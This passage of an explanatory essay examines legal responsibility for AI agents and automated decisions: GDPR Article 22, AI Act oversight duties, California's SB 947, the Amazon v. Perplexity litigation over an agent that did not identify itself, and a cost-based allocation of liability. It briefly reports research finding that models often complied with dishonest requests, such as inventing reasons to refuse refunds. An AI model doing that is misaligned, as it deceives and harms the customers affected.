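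Without this ruling, the applicant might have had no one to complain to under Article 22, because the bank could have said that its staff made the decision and SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing. In effect, the court looked at who had real authority rather than formal authority. But it did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Counting how often staff follow a score can't show how heavily they rely on it, because they may follow it after careful thought. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to use the contract exception.

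The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use for hiring and lenders use for credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, reverse their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

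These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

California has passed a narrower law, SB 947, that will take effect sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they "primarily" rely on one, a person must corroborate its output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, and the employer can't use output that the person can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that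 it relied primarily on a system. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Does an unread approval count?

Suppose an employer's system recommends dismissing 100 workers, and a manager approves the whole list in an hour, spending an average of 36 seconds on each worker.

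Her approval would do little to reduce the employer's liability under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, because the employer is responsible for its system whether or not she approved the action. If anything, her haste would be evidence of negligence.

It would probably fail under the GDPR as well. Guidance from European data protection authorities treats a decision as solely automated if somebody routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence over it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and she must actually consider it.

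Responsibility is less clear under the AI Act. The developer could comply by giving the manager good explanations and a working way to reject each recommendation, even if she never used them. The employer's position is weaker because it must give its overseers the necessary support, and 36 seconds per case is little support. No court has yet had to decide this question.

In California, the employer could argue that it had not relied *solely* on the system, because a manager approved the list. But it would then have to show that she corroborated each recommendation, which she could hardly have done in 36 seconds. Its best defense might be that the system was only one factor among several, since the law doesn't define "primarily".

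Enforcement may be the weaker part of the California law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can pursue. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for damages. If properly corroborating a dismissal costs an employer $100 in staff time, the penalty alone justifies the expense only when the chance of paying it exceeds 20 per cent. Other remedies and bad publicity may add to the incentive.

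Compliance with all of these rules is hard to verify, because a log records that a reviewer clicked "approve" but not whether she thought about the decision. Regulators could also ask for records such as the time spent on each case, how often the reviewer disagreed, and how many planted errors she caught. Even then, a conscientious reviewer may miss mistakes, for the same reasons that any supervision of agents is difficult.

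Someone who reviews an agent's decisions in name only can also end up taking the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The manager who was given an hour to review 100 dismissals had no time to judge them, but she signed them all. If a court held only her responsible, it would let off whoever set the time limit.

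### May an agent use its owner's account?

In the cases so far, the company that ran the system was clearly responsible. It is less obvious who is acting when one company builds an agent, a customer directs it, and it works on a third party's website. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its agent to find something on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store, and that the agent did not identify itself to Amazon. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California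 law.

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the account holders had agreed to.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted the order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the agent's help. The agent, the court said, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

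Perplexity compared its agent to a browser that fills in a saved address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were controlling the agent. Amazon's point has some force, because the user may have typed only "find me a kettle" while Perplexity's model chose every click. The court relied heavily on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. It might rule differently on an agent that did the same shopping but ran entirely on its developer's servers.

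The judges did not rule that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, who may be breaking Amazon's rules if they are the ones accessing the site.

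Amazon has since relied more on those rules. The appeals court turned down another attempt to stop Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On 1 December a judge cut back the amended complaint but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

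Calling the agent a tool could also leave nobody guilty of a crime. The federal law covers only intentional access. Someone who asks an agent to book a gym class may not intend it to exploit a flaw in the booking system, the developer may not have "accessed" anything, and nobody can prosecute the agent. This gap is smaller in civil law, where carelessness can be enough to make someone liable.

### A right to delegate

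In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask what the rule should be and define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent use privileges she already has. She can withdraw that authority at any time. The agent acts in her name and can do only what she could do by hand. The right would not let an agent copy a site's data wholesale or defeat the site's security.

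In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they know how they will share the gains. Under *platform control*, the platform can refuse any agent, and under *user control* it can refuse none. Under *certified delegation*, it must admit agents that meet a standard for things like security, audit records and limits on traffic, and may refuse the rest.

A simplified example shows how the three rules work. Suppose an agent that shops on a platform creates £90 of value, and the provider must first spend £32 adapting it to the site. If the platform can refuse the agent, the user, the provider and the platform are all indispensable, and each can bargain for a third. The provider expects £30, which is less than the £32 it would spend, so it never builds the agent. If the platform can't refuse, the user and the provider get £45 each, which leaves the provider £13 after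 its costs.

But suppose the agent also does £15 of harm to other customers, which a £10 safeguard would prevent. Under user control, the provider has no reason to buy the safeguard because the harm falls on other people. Under certified delegation, the provider has to buy it and still makes £3. The result depends on the standard. If the standard required a £14 safeguard, the safeguard would still cost less than the harm it prevents, but the provider would not build the agent.

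Zhang and Xu conclude that the best rule depends on the platform: user control is more attractive where most of the value comes from the user's and the provider's efforts, and platform control is more attractive where an agent could expose other people's private messages. Their simulations illustrate the argument and are not estimates for any real dispute.

The proposal depends on who certifies the agents. If Amazon set the standard, it would get its veto back. Amazon has genuine security concerns, but it also has a commercial interest in people seeing its pages. Perplexity claims that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Certificates are also useless if agents hide what they are, because the platform can't tell which visitors to check.

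### Who should pay?

These cases are mostly about who *did* something. Economists who study law often ask instead who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, an approach associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

The main candidates for responsibility are the user who instructs the agent, the deployer who puts it to work and sets its permissions, and the developer who built it. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same refund agent, and doctored photos cost each shop £30 a year. Each shop could check photos for £20 a year, which comes to £200,000 a year across all the shops. The developer could train the agent to spot most of the fakes for £50,000. The developer should bear this loss because training the agent costs less than having every shop check photos.

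Responsibility shifts to the shop if it connects the agent to a bank account with no payment limit. The shop can set a limit in five minutes, whereas the developer would have to inspect every customer's settings to find the mistake. Similarly, a manager who tells the agent to invent reasons for refusing claims could prevent the harm by not asking. The developer may still deserve some of the blame, since Köbis and colleagues found that models often complied with dishonest requests that many people refused.

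Assigning liability in this way is difficult in practice. A court would have to work out what each precaution would have cost. Often more than one party should have taken precautions, and a shop that knows the developer will pay for everything has little reason to set a payment limit. The injured person may also not know whether the model, the settings or the instructions were at fault.

A reasonable compromise is to let the injured person claim from the deployer, as Moffatt did, and let the deployer recover the money from the developer if a fault in the model caused the harm. The customer knows which shop refused the refund, and the shop has the logs. This works less well when the deployer is a small business that had to accept the developer's standard terms, because those terms may prevent it from recovering the money. It also fails if the deployer can't afford to pay the injured person,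 so a legislature might require insurance for agents that could do serious damage.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a direct claim against developers. It treats software as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, damage to property or loss of personal data from a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer if an agent wrongly refused them a refund.
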